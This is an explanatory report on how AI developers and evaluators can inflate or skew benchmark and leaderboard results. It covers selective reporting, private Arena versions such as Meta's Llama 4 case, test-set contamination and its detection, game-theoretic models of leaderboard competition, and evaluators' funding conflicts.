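Unlike bond issuers, who could shop for a rating but couldn't write their own, AI developers run many benchmarks on their own models and publish the results. *GardenBench* (2026) describes language model evaluation as largely a closed-door practice, in which developers often publish selectively and outsiders have sometimes measured lower scores than the developer reported.

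A developer can honestly raise its score on a software repair test by building a model that repairs software better. It can also train on tasks that resemble the test, pick favourable test settings, publish only the good results, enter a special version of the model, or train on the answers. These methods are listed roughly from legitimate to deceptive, though a lot depends on what the developer tells readers.

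### Practising for the test

Many benchmarks come with practice questions, separate from the test, that developers are free to train on. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) at Inria, a French research institute, built a family of French-English models. They trained one version of their mid-sized model on the practice sets of some benchmarks and other instructional material, and its average score rose only from 56.3% to 57.0%.

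Practice tasks can also closely imitate the test questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that choosing training examples to closely resemble the test has much the same effect as memorising it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which masked or altered copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as clean training data on the same subject. Readers can't tell from the score alone which kind of practice produced it.

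### Favourable settings and selective results

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the test. OpenAI reported a much higher score for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, than the researcher Alejandro Cuadron got when he ran the benchmark himself (Reiter 2025). OpenAI had changed the set-up in a way that the computer scientist Ehud Reiter thinks was perhaps justifiable, but that made comparisons with other models meaningless.

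The setting that gives a model a higher score is sometimes also the fair one. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis raised its scores for Meta's Llama 4 after starting to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Godey and colleagues tested chat models with and without the formatting meant for such models, and reported the higher result for each task. Taking the better of two noisy scores slightly inflates the result, but they did the same for rival models and explained their method.

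Selective publication is harder to study, because nobody outside the company sees the missing results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for indirect signs of it. It estimated models' general ability twice, first from benchmarks on which a leading developer had published at least one score, then from benchmarks on which none had. If developers train for the benchmarks they advertise, or publish only when they do well, their models should look more capable on the first group. The difference was no larger than chance could explain.

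That is some evidence against a large industry-wide effect. But the study counts a benchmark as advertised for every developer once any of them has reported a score on it, so it could easily miss one company favouring one test.

### Private versions on Arena

The most detailed evidence of selective reporting comes from Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* covers about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of its researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

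From January to March 2025, the researchers collected match-ups from the live site and asked the anonymous models who had built them. They found 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. These counts are approximate because models don't always identify their maker correctly. A developer could test many versions, release the one that voters liked best and leave the other scores unpublished.

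To see what a developer gains from this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every request the model gets. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of match-ups, while the start-up Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

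This data is useful because voters send some of the same requests again. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. The researchers trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data, then tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with a language model as judge. The copy trained without Arena data beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time. The win rate rose to 42.7% with 30% Arena data and to 49.9% with 70%, more than double the rate without any. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order. The Arena data made the model's answers more appealing to Arena's users, or at least to the judge, without improving its general knowledge.

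The study also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old requests while other models are tested on new ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

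| Claim in the study | Arena's reply | What is still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data | Open models made up 40.9% | Very little: adding the study's figure for open-weight models gives 38.6% |
| Private testing can add about 100 points | About 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive | How much the versions really differ |
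| Identical models got different scores | The gap is within the margin of error | Nothing: both statements are true |
| Large developers got special treatment | Any developer can test as many versions as Arena has room for, and Cohere had tested nine in 2025 | Whether smaller developers knew this |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | Arena had published its policy in March 2024 | Whether the policy made clear that developers could test several versions |
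| Arena data can improve results by 112% | ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters | The size of the gain on Arena itself |
| Arena showed large developers' models more often | It shows the best models more often, whoever built them, to give visitors a better experience | Whether the extra data gives those developers an unfair advantage |

Arena promised to state that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the published policy hadn't been clear. It also promised to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

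The study gives two figures, about 100 points from ten versions in its summary and about 50 from twenty in its main text. Both come from a simulation. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions.

A rating based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 27 identical versions would therefore score about 13 points too high, which is close to Arena's estimate. An error that large matters near the top, where 11 points separated first from second place in November 2026, but new votes will gradually remove the excess.

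If 27 versions truly differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the best will probably be about 50 points above the average, and new votes won't remove that lead. Arena says that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good defence only if voters prefer that version because it is more useful, not just because they like its style.

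The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first public response missed the main issue, that developers could withhold their other scores. Arena replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The study recommends publishing every score, including those of private versions, and the two sides never settled the disagreement.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. Its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI* (Malik, 2025) noted that this version ranked second, but it was not the one the public could download. Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but a reader could easily miss the word, and the announcement's short description didn't explain how the version differed from the public one.

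In a statement on 8 April, which Willison also quotes, Arena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the match-ups, added the public version to the leaderboard and said it would update its policies to prevent a repeat. The ranked version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

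The public version did much worse. In Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview published later that month, the host said it ranked 35th. It was a reasonably good model by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release.

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Patel that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of Arena, and that the released model had no such tuning. He also said that optimising too much for such tests had "led us astray", because it had not produced the best product or the most usage. His criticism of the leaderboard deserves some scepticism because he had a disappointing rank to explain away, but he had no obvious reason to invent the tuning.

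In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said Zuckerberg had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Neowin reported that a Meta executive had denied manipulation at the time of the release. LeCun was starting his own company and openly criticized Meta, but his account fits what Zuckerberg had already said about Arena.

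### Training on the answers

Using different models for different benchmarks is misleading, but each score still reflects what one of those models can do. If a model is contaminated, meaning it has trained on the test questions, its score may not reflect its ability.

Investigators can check in several ways whether a model was trained on a test's questions. If the training text is public, they can search it for the questions; otherwise, they have to study the model. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) divides the methods for studying the model into four groups. One group examines the text a model generates, for example by checking whether it can complete a question from the first half. Another alters the questions and checks whether the score falls. The other two measure whether the test's wording is suspiciously predictable to the model, one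 by comparing it with another model and the other by using that model alone.

All of these checks can fail. A search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations. Later training can also erase the signs of predictability, especially training that rewards a model for answers people like.

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how training on a test's problems affects scores. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on web text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to nearly the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy dropped back to practically zero, so the models had memorised solutions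 rather than learned mathematics.

These models had at most 344 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model has. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but training on more fresh text reduced the effect. It is therefore hard to say how many copies a leading model would need.

Rewording doesn't always expose contamination. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and nothing to indicate which was right. He made two copies of each model and taught each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. On tasks whose answers they hadn't seen, the copies were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language.

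After Singh paraphrased the tasks, the gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points. This probably differs from Schaeffer's result because Singh's models had to remember only one short fact per task, while Schaeffer's had to reproduce a whole solution. A check based on rewording would have caught Schaeffer's models but not Singh's.

Godey and colleagues tested contamination on a more realistic scale. They continued training their models on data that included the test questions and answers from common benchmarks, and openly released the resulting models under the name Garlic. Their largest model's MMLU score rose from 52% to 80%. Its average across benchmarks rose from 66% to 81%, about level with Mistral Small, a commercial model of the same size that had scored far higher than the original.

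Cheating had limits. The mid-sized model needed a mixture with 16% test material to match Qwen-2-7B, a similar model from Alibaba, and another language model judged its stories to be less coherent and original than before. But it didn't do worse on tests missing from the mixture, and on one of them, a set of healthcare questions, its score rose from 39% to as much as 56%. An investigator who expected a contaminated model to do badly on an unfamiliar test would have missed the contamination.

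### When does contamination pay?

Godey and colleagues also analyse contamination as a game between developers. Each developer chooses, deliberately or through neglect, a level of contamination *c*. Contamination brings an advantage on benchmarks, *m*, a loss of model quality, *α*, and a probability of detection, *p(c)*, that rises with *c*.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, two equally good developers compete for the same customers. With full contamination, a developer would take $100 million of business from its rival but lose $40 million because its model is worse. Partial contamination reduces both figures proportionally. Exposure costs the developer $120 million. The table shows what a developer gains if its rival does not contaminate.

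| Contamination | Edge minus quality cost | Net gain if the chance of exposure is c² | Net gain if the chance of exposure is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 million | $4.8 million | −$6 million |
| 25% | $15 million | $7.5 million | −$15 million |
| 50% | $30 million | $0 | −$30 million |
| 100% | $60 million | −$60 million | −$60 million |

If the chance of exposure is c², where c is the contamination level, a developer with 25% contamination has about a 6% chance of exposure, and no other level earns it more, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore choose 25%. Neither gains an advantage over the other, and each is $17.5 million worse off than if both had stayed clean. Neither wants to clean up alone, because it would lose $25 million of business to the other.

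If the chance of exposure is c, every level of contamination loses money, so no developer contaminates. Investigators always catch full contamination in both versions, but they catch mild cases at different rates. Developers also don't contaminate if customers care so much about quality that a developer loses more from a worse model than it gains from higher benchmark scores.

Godey and colleagues think the field today is closer to the version in which everyone contaminates. They believe developers get more credit for an edge on well-known benchmarks than for better writing, so *m* is greater than *α*, and they know of no method that identifies mild contamination with high confidence. If investors began to trade on the score and the edge became worth $160 million, the most profitable level of contamination in the example would double to 50%, unless the cost of exposure rose too.

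### Accident or intent?

Contamination can easily happen by accident. Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, compared with 1% for its predecessor.

The software that developers use to select good training text may favor leaked benchmark questions, even if nobody intends to cheat. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions among about 100,000 web pages and had four of these filters rank everything by quality. The filter used for OLMo 2 placed every hidden question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. A developer that kept only the top 5% of pages would make such a question about 20 times as common in its data.

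Even finding test questions in a model's training data doesn't prove that they raised its score. OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the rest. But EuroLLM, a European model with different training data, also scored higher on those questions than on the rest, by 6.4 points. Those questions may be easier, or they may have leaked into both models' data.

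Developers can also neglect to remove test questions from their training data, which falls somewhere between accident and intent. Godey and colleagues considered removing them from theirs and decided against it, partly because they would be comparing their models with those of rivals who hadn't done so. They were unusually frank about this. A company under pressure from investors would have at least as much reason to make the same choice.

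The training experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that a model can overfit to Arena, but a developer might train on Arena's requests just to please people who ask similar things. The 27 private versions are ambiguous too, since developers often finish a project with several candidates and have to choose one. The special version of Maverick is much better evidence of intent, because Meta tuned it for voters, advertised its score and released a different model. None of this shows that Meta trained on test answers.

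An investigator would probably need internal messages or the training data itself to prove that a developer deliberately trained a model on test questions. OLMo 2's contamination was discovered only because its developer had published the data, and a company that keeps its data secret avoids this check.

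## Does competing for rank make models better, or more alike?

Training a model on tasks like those in a test may make it more useful, or only more familiar with the test's format. If every developer trains for the same tests, users may end up choosing between near-identical models. Several research groups have modelled these concerns as formal games, and one has compared its game with two and a half years of Arena ratings.

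### Practising the type of question

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that such practice distorts comparisons, though they don't regard it as cheating. They tested 56 base models (those not yet trained to chat or follow instructions) on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

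The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test. In a second experiment, they gave only some copies of the older models this kind of training. Those copies gained about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the lead the experiment was meant to reproduce.

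The newer models' lead depended heavily on the format of the questions. In MMLU, the model picks from four listed answers. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and the newer models had no significant lead on either test. When the researchers rewrote both tests in MMLU's format, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. When they switched MMLU to the other format, the lead fell from 7 points to less than one. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't clearly know more, and memorised answers can't explain a lead that depends on the format.

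The comparison holds training computing constant, so it doesn't show that models had stopped improving. Models trained with more computing still scored higher after equal practice. Some newer models were also much cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters and took a similar amount of computing to train.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found something similar in models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The models' developers had reported an average gain of 27 points over the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wang and Heckel gave every model, including the base model, one problem with its answer, then trained it on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer it gave most often. This nearly closed the gap between the fine-tuned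 models and the base model. Models did almost as well on questions left out of this training, so exposure to the test's own questions explains little of the result. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1 kept a lead, so some of the extra training had added more than familiarity with the task.

Users who won't train a model further still benefit if it has already learned how to approach their task. But investors and buyers are misled if they take that familiarity with the task for a general advance in ability.

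### When overtaking is cheap

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) worked out how much developers would practise if only rank mattered. In their game, each model has a fixed ability that the developers know and the evaluator doesn't. Practice raises the score, but each extra bit helps less than the last and costs at least as much. They also assume that catching up doesn't get easier for a weaker model at higher scores.

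They proved that if the competition settles, nobody practises and the models rank in order of ability. It settles only if this holds for every pair of neighbours in the ranking:

cost of overtaking the model above ≥ extra reward for its rank

Suppose model A scores 80 without practice and model B scores 78. Each extra point costs either developer $1 million, first place is worth $5 million more than second, and a tie goes to A. B's developer spends just over $2 million to take first place. A's developer can respond by spending $3 million to reach 83, which B's developer would have to spend more than $5 million to beat. But once B's developer stops practising, A's developer has no reason to keep spending $3 million, so it cuts back and B can overtake again.

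If first place were worth only $1 million more than second, B's developer wouldn't bother. Tying money to rank therefore makes an endless race more likely, especially when scores are close. Chen and colleagues considered only outcomes in which each developer settles on one level of practice, and they left out noise in the scores.

They propose giving every model the same practice before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. They tried this with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without equal practice, one model could overtake another with 18 extra training steps. After 3,000 practice steps for every model, overtaking would take 384,668 extra steps. That figure comes from extending a fitted curve to more than 100 times the range of the data, so it shows only that overtaking would take far more training.

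### Dividing investment between skills

Because ability is fixed in that game, competition can't produce a better model. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume instead that all investment builds real skill. Each developer divides its investment among skills such as coding and mathematics, and tries to maximise its win rate minus its costs:

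payoff of i = 1/(N − 1) × Σⱼ Σₖ wₖ × σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(total investment of i)

Here N is the number of developers, j indexes developer i's rivals, and k indexes the skills. θᵢₖ is developer i's level in skill k, and wₖ is that skill's weight in the evaluation. The function σ turns a difference in level into a chance of winning, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and c is the cost. Each developer also has a production function, which gives the skill levels its investment produces.

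A stable outcome must exist if costs don't flatten out as investment grows and the returns to investment diminish fast enough. With one skill and a production function f, the condition on returns is that −f″/f′² is at least the maximum of σ″/σ′. For the Bradley-Terry curve, that maximum is 1. If f is a × log(1 + investment), the left side is 1/a, so the condition holds whenever a is 1 or less. If returns don't diminish, a developer that is behind may do best by leapfrogging its rival, and there may be no stable outcome.

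In the paper's main example, two developers compete on two equally weighted skills, and each unit of investment costs 1/18. The first developer reaches a level of log(1 + investment) in skill one and a quarter of that in skill two. The second developer's strengths are reversed. In the stable outcome, each developer invests one unit in its stronger skill and nothing in the other.

We can check this by comparing what investment in each skill brings in with what it costs. Each developer's level in its strong skill is log 2, or 0.69, and the other developer's level in that skill is zero, so each wins two thirds of comparisons on its strong skill and one third on its weak one. At that gap, the chance of winning rises at a rate of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 per unit of skill. More investment in the strong skill therefore brings in ½ × 2/9 × ½ = 1/18 per unit, which equals its cost. Investment in the weak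 skill would bring in ½ × 2/9 × ¼ = 1/36 per unit, half its cost.

The first row of this table is the paper's example, and the other rows follow from the same equations. Similarity ranges from 0, when the two models' skills don't overlap, to 1, when they have the same skills in the same proportions.

| Yield of the weaker skill, relative to the stronger | Investment in stronger skill | Investment in weaker skill | Best level available in each skill | Similarity |
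|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1 |

Each developer specialises completely in one skill as long as it is at least twice as productive in that skill as in the other. As developers' methods become more alike, their models become more alike too, but also better. An improvement changes the most votes when two models are evenly matched, so close rivals invest more even in the skill they were already good at. Each developer still wins half the comparisons in every case, so the extra spending benefits users but not the developers.

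Developers can produce similar models even when their methods are very different. In another of the paper's examples, two such developers both concentrate on the skill that carries 65% of the weight, and their models' skills end up in almost identical proportions. When the evaluator in this game changes its weights, it also changes what developers build.

### Would users prefer specialists?

Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, are more pessimistic about win rates. They assume that users can choose a different model for each task but sometimes choose the wrong one, most often when two models are close in quality. They also assume that a developer entering the market has a fixed amount of quality to divide among tasks. They prove that a strong enough entrant seeking the highest win rate will spread its quality so that it wins equally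 often on every task, even though users would gain more from a model that specialized.

In one of the paper's examples, the existing model has a quality of 5 on each of two tasks, and the entrant has 12 points to divide between them. The last two columns add the effect on users and the result under a different scoring rule.

| Entrant's quality on the two tasks | Average win rate | Total quality users receive | Total weighted win rate |
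|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 17.0 | 12.0 |

The entrant gets the higher win rate by being slightly better at both tasks, because win rate ignores the margin of victory. Donahue and Raghavan therefore propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies the chance of being chosen by the quality of the answer. This would require users to rate answers as well as choose between them, and people are less reliable at rating.

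The users' gain from specialists depends on two generous assumptions: that the entrant can put all 12 points into one task without diminishing returns, and that users can easily switch between models. In Donahue and Raghavan's simulation with 13 types of task and a maximum score of 10 on each, the weighted rule led the entrant to score 10 on twelve types and zero on the thirteenth. A user who pays for only one model might prefer the all-rounder.

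They also studied two existing developers making small improvements. With only two models, one's gain in win rate is the other's loss. Both developers therefore gain most by improving on the task where their models are most evenly matched, so both work on that one. Users would do best if the two worked on different tasks.

Improving a model can leave users worse off by drawing them away from a better one. Suppose one model's answers are worth 5 and a rival's improve from 1 to 4. Users then choose the rival 27% of the time instead of 2%, and the average value of the answers they get falls from 4.9 to 4.7.

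### What happened on Arena

Raman and colleagues looked for these patterns in Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026. They used eight categories of request, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each developer's highest-rated model, they removed the effects of overall strength and of the category, which left that model's relative strengths and weaknesses.

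Pairs of developers were no more alike than pairs in randomly shuffled data. This is weaker evidence of variety than it sounds, because subtracting each category's average makes strengths and weaknesses cancel out across developers, so the average similarity had to be close to zero. The subtraction would also hide any shift that all the developers made together, such as moving money from creative writing into coding.

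There is better evidence that developers' particular strengths last. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was on the same side of the average in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always relatively strong in creative writing. If each quarter's result were a coin toss, we would expect fewer than one such combination, but the quarters are not independent, because a developer's successive models are related and some remain its best for several quarters. These strengths and weaknesses first grew and then shrank, so developers' best models have recently become more alike in this respect.

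Developers also improved most where they were weakest. Across 106 releases by 12 developers, each additional 10 points behind the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next top model. Noise in the votes would produce some of this pattern, because an unluckily low rating tends to be followed by a higher one, but the researchers found that correcting for this made little difference.

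The researchers couldn't correct for real quirks of individual models. If one model happens to turn out badly at mathematics, the developer's next model will probably be better even if the developer puts no more resources into mathematics. The paper's follow-up test also gives little support to the idea that rivals drive the catching up. Once the researchers accounted for how good a developer's old model was in a category, having a stronger rival in that category did not predict a better new model.

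The top of the leaderboard has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place fell by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Arena's reliance on votes may explain some of this. If two models both answer an easy request well, voters have little reason to prefer either, so their ratings will be close even if the models differ on harder work.

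*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) argues that first place is a poorer guide to ability when many models score close together, because the best of several close scores, like the best of several credit ratings, is partly luck. If ten models would each get 70% right in the long run and their errors are independent, the winner of a 500-question test will score about 73% on average. Halving that three-point excess takes about four times as many questions.

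Users have also spread out across developers. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares, so four developers with equal shares count as four, but one with 70% and three with 10% each count as 1.9. Even so, 70% of traffic went to highly rated models, those within 150 points of Arena's leader. The true share may be higher, because Raman and colleagues could match only about 71% of the traffic to models on Arena and counted the rest as outside that range.

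### Does rank steer research?

There is direct evidence that benchmarks influence how developers train models. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Google and Meta chose the mix of training data for Gemma and Llama 3 by comparing benchmark results across extensive trials. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that uses benchmarks to select individual documents. It scores 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a classifier on those scores, and uses the classifier to filter a pool more than 1,000 times larger. Even the top documents only moderately resemble the questions, so the method isn't a way of copying the answers, but the choice of benchmarks still partly affects what the model is trained on.

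This evidence doesn't show that rank, or the money attached to it, changed anyone's research. Developers need to compare training data even without a public leaderboard, and they might have chosen the same tests anyway. None of these studies includes data on developers' budgets, so a higher coding score could mean that a developer moved researchers onto coding, bought more computing power for everything, or added a cheap set of practice problems.

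The games can't settle this either, because their answers are built into their assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that all effort goes into test practice, while Raman and colleagues assume that all investment builds real skill. The equal-practice experiments come closest to separating practice from skill. For the base models of 2023 and 2024, they suggest that most of the newer models' advantage at a given amount of computing came from practice.

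Nobody appears to have run the same check on the catch-up that Raman and colleagues found. A researcher could take a developer's old and new models, give both the same training in the category where the developer had been weak, and measure how much of the new model's improvement over the old one remained. That requires permission to train the models, but most of the top developers on Arena keep their best models' weights private.

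## Who pays the evaluators, and does it matter?

Developers decide how closely outsiders can examine their models, and several also pay the organisations that rank them. Some evaluators sell tests to developers, and at least one sells them training data. The non-profits rely mostly on donations, but OpenAI paid one of them to write a well-known mathematics benchmark.

### Arena

Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. A month later it raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *LMArena raises $100M at $600M valuation to expand AI benchmarking platform* (2025). In January 2026 investors put in another $150 million, which made the company worth $1.7 billion with their money counted, as Cooley, the law firm that advised Arena, reported in *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series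 A* (2026).

Arena's revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells developers and other companies detailed reports on how Arena's users judged their models. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put annualised revenue at $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million in June 2026. Annualised revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so $100 million is roughly $8 million a month. Customers pay for the testing they use, so sales could fall quickly if a few left.

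The Information names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as Arena's customers. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, infers from Arena's rapid growth that a few big customers supplied most of its early revenue. If so, Arena depends on them much as the rating agencies depended on the few banks that arranged mortgage securities. Sacra reports that Design Arena, a smaller leaderboard with about ten staff, also earns most of its money from private evaluations and data for developers.

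Customers buy Arena's reports to improve their models as well as to measure them. Arena's chief executive says the company competes for the same money as firms that sell human feedback for training. Arena also shares users' conversations with developers after removing identifying details. Money could therefore affect the ranking without any favouritism. A developer that pays for more feedback from Arena's users can build a model those users prefer, and that model will win more votes under the same rules as every other model.

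When it launched the paid service, LMArena promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gives the detailed rules. Arena won't stop testing a public model once it has started, and it publishes the score. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and Arena shares that model's results only with the developer. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. This requirement is aimed at the kind of switch Meta made with Llama 4. The rules don't separate the staff who sell evaluations from the staff who run the leaderboard.

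### Artificial Analysis and Scale AI

In the Latent Space podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the founders of Artificial Analysis said it has two main groups of customers: large companies, which subscribe to its reports on choosing and running AI models, and AI companies, which pay it to test their products privately. Nobody pays to appear on the public site. The firm had just over 20 staff in January 2026 and doesn't appear to have published its revenue.

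Developers sometimes give the firm a private connection to a model, which could perform better than the one ordinary customers use. To guard against this, the firm repeats the tests through accounts that developers can't trace to it. The founders say no developer has objected, because each wants to be sure that its rivals can't cheat.

Artificial Analysis lists eight individual backers, some of whom have ties to developers it ranks. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross joined Meta in 2025, and Adam D'Angelo has served on OpenAI's board. Another backer, Shawn Wang, conducted the interview in which the founders explained how they stay independent. Andrew Ng is also an investor, which his company's newsletter disclosed in its article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

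In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had worked with Google DeepMind to launch DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, which tests office work on complicated visual files. Artificial Analysis also compares Google's models with others on its site. A developer that designs a test can choose tasks that suit its own models, even if no money changes hands.

Evaluators also make many technical choices that help some models more than others. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis updated one test in its index and began using an OpenAI model to check answers on three others. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but one of Meta's models gained 2.7 points. The same models stayed at the top. The firm said it chose the new checker because it agreed well with human judgement. Nothing suggests favouritism here, but an outsider would struggle to detect it in a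 change like this.

Scale AI has a more direct conflict of interest. It sells developers the human-written examples they use in training, and since 2024 it has ranked models on its SEAL leaderboards, using private questions and its own experts. Bansal and Maini (2025) point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that Scale was ranking models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. After that, a leaderboard run by Scale would be comparing models from its biggest shareholder with those of competitors.

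### Selling the lessons and marking the exam

Private leaderboards like Scale's make contamination less likely, but Bansal and Maini argue that an evaluator that also sells training data has a reason to write tests that suit its customers' models. They add that even an evaluator acting in good faith may use the same experts to write training examples and to judge answers, and those experts may prefer models trained on their examples.

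Bansal and Maini tested the effect of shared experts, using language models in place of people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had almost equal Arena ratings, each answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then responded to 805 new requests, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy had done better.

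| Judge | Preferred the copy trained by GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained by Claude | Resulting rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% | GPT-4o's copy ahead by 7 points |
| Claude | 39.1% | 60.9% | Claude's copy ahead by 81 points |

If the two judges were equally biased, a fair result would be halfway between their results, with Claude's copy winning about 55% of the time. Each judge would then have raised its own copy's share by about 6 percentage points and shifted the rating gap by 44 points. Arena's leading models are so close in rating that a bias of that size could completely change their order.

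It's hard to say whether human experts would be as biased. Language models tend to recognise and prefer text like their own, and a company's experts probably differ from one another more than repeated answers from one model do. The experiment also involved no payments, so it is evidence about the effect of shared experts, not of money. Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in Scale's actual rankings.

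### Grants and early access

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that runs benchmarks and tracks AI progress, gets most of its money from grants and donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists amounts totaling about $50 million since 2022. About $48 million of that came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient doesn't sell AI models, but its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, another Epoch donor.

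Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and for the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. It says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes when it chooses partners. It also invests part of its funds in AI and chip shares, so that it will have more money if AI becomes more important. In principle, an evaluator with such shares gains if its results raise their prices, but one benchmark result is unlikely to change the value of a diversified portfolio much, and Epoch discloses the practice.

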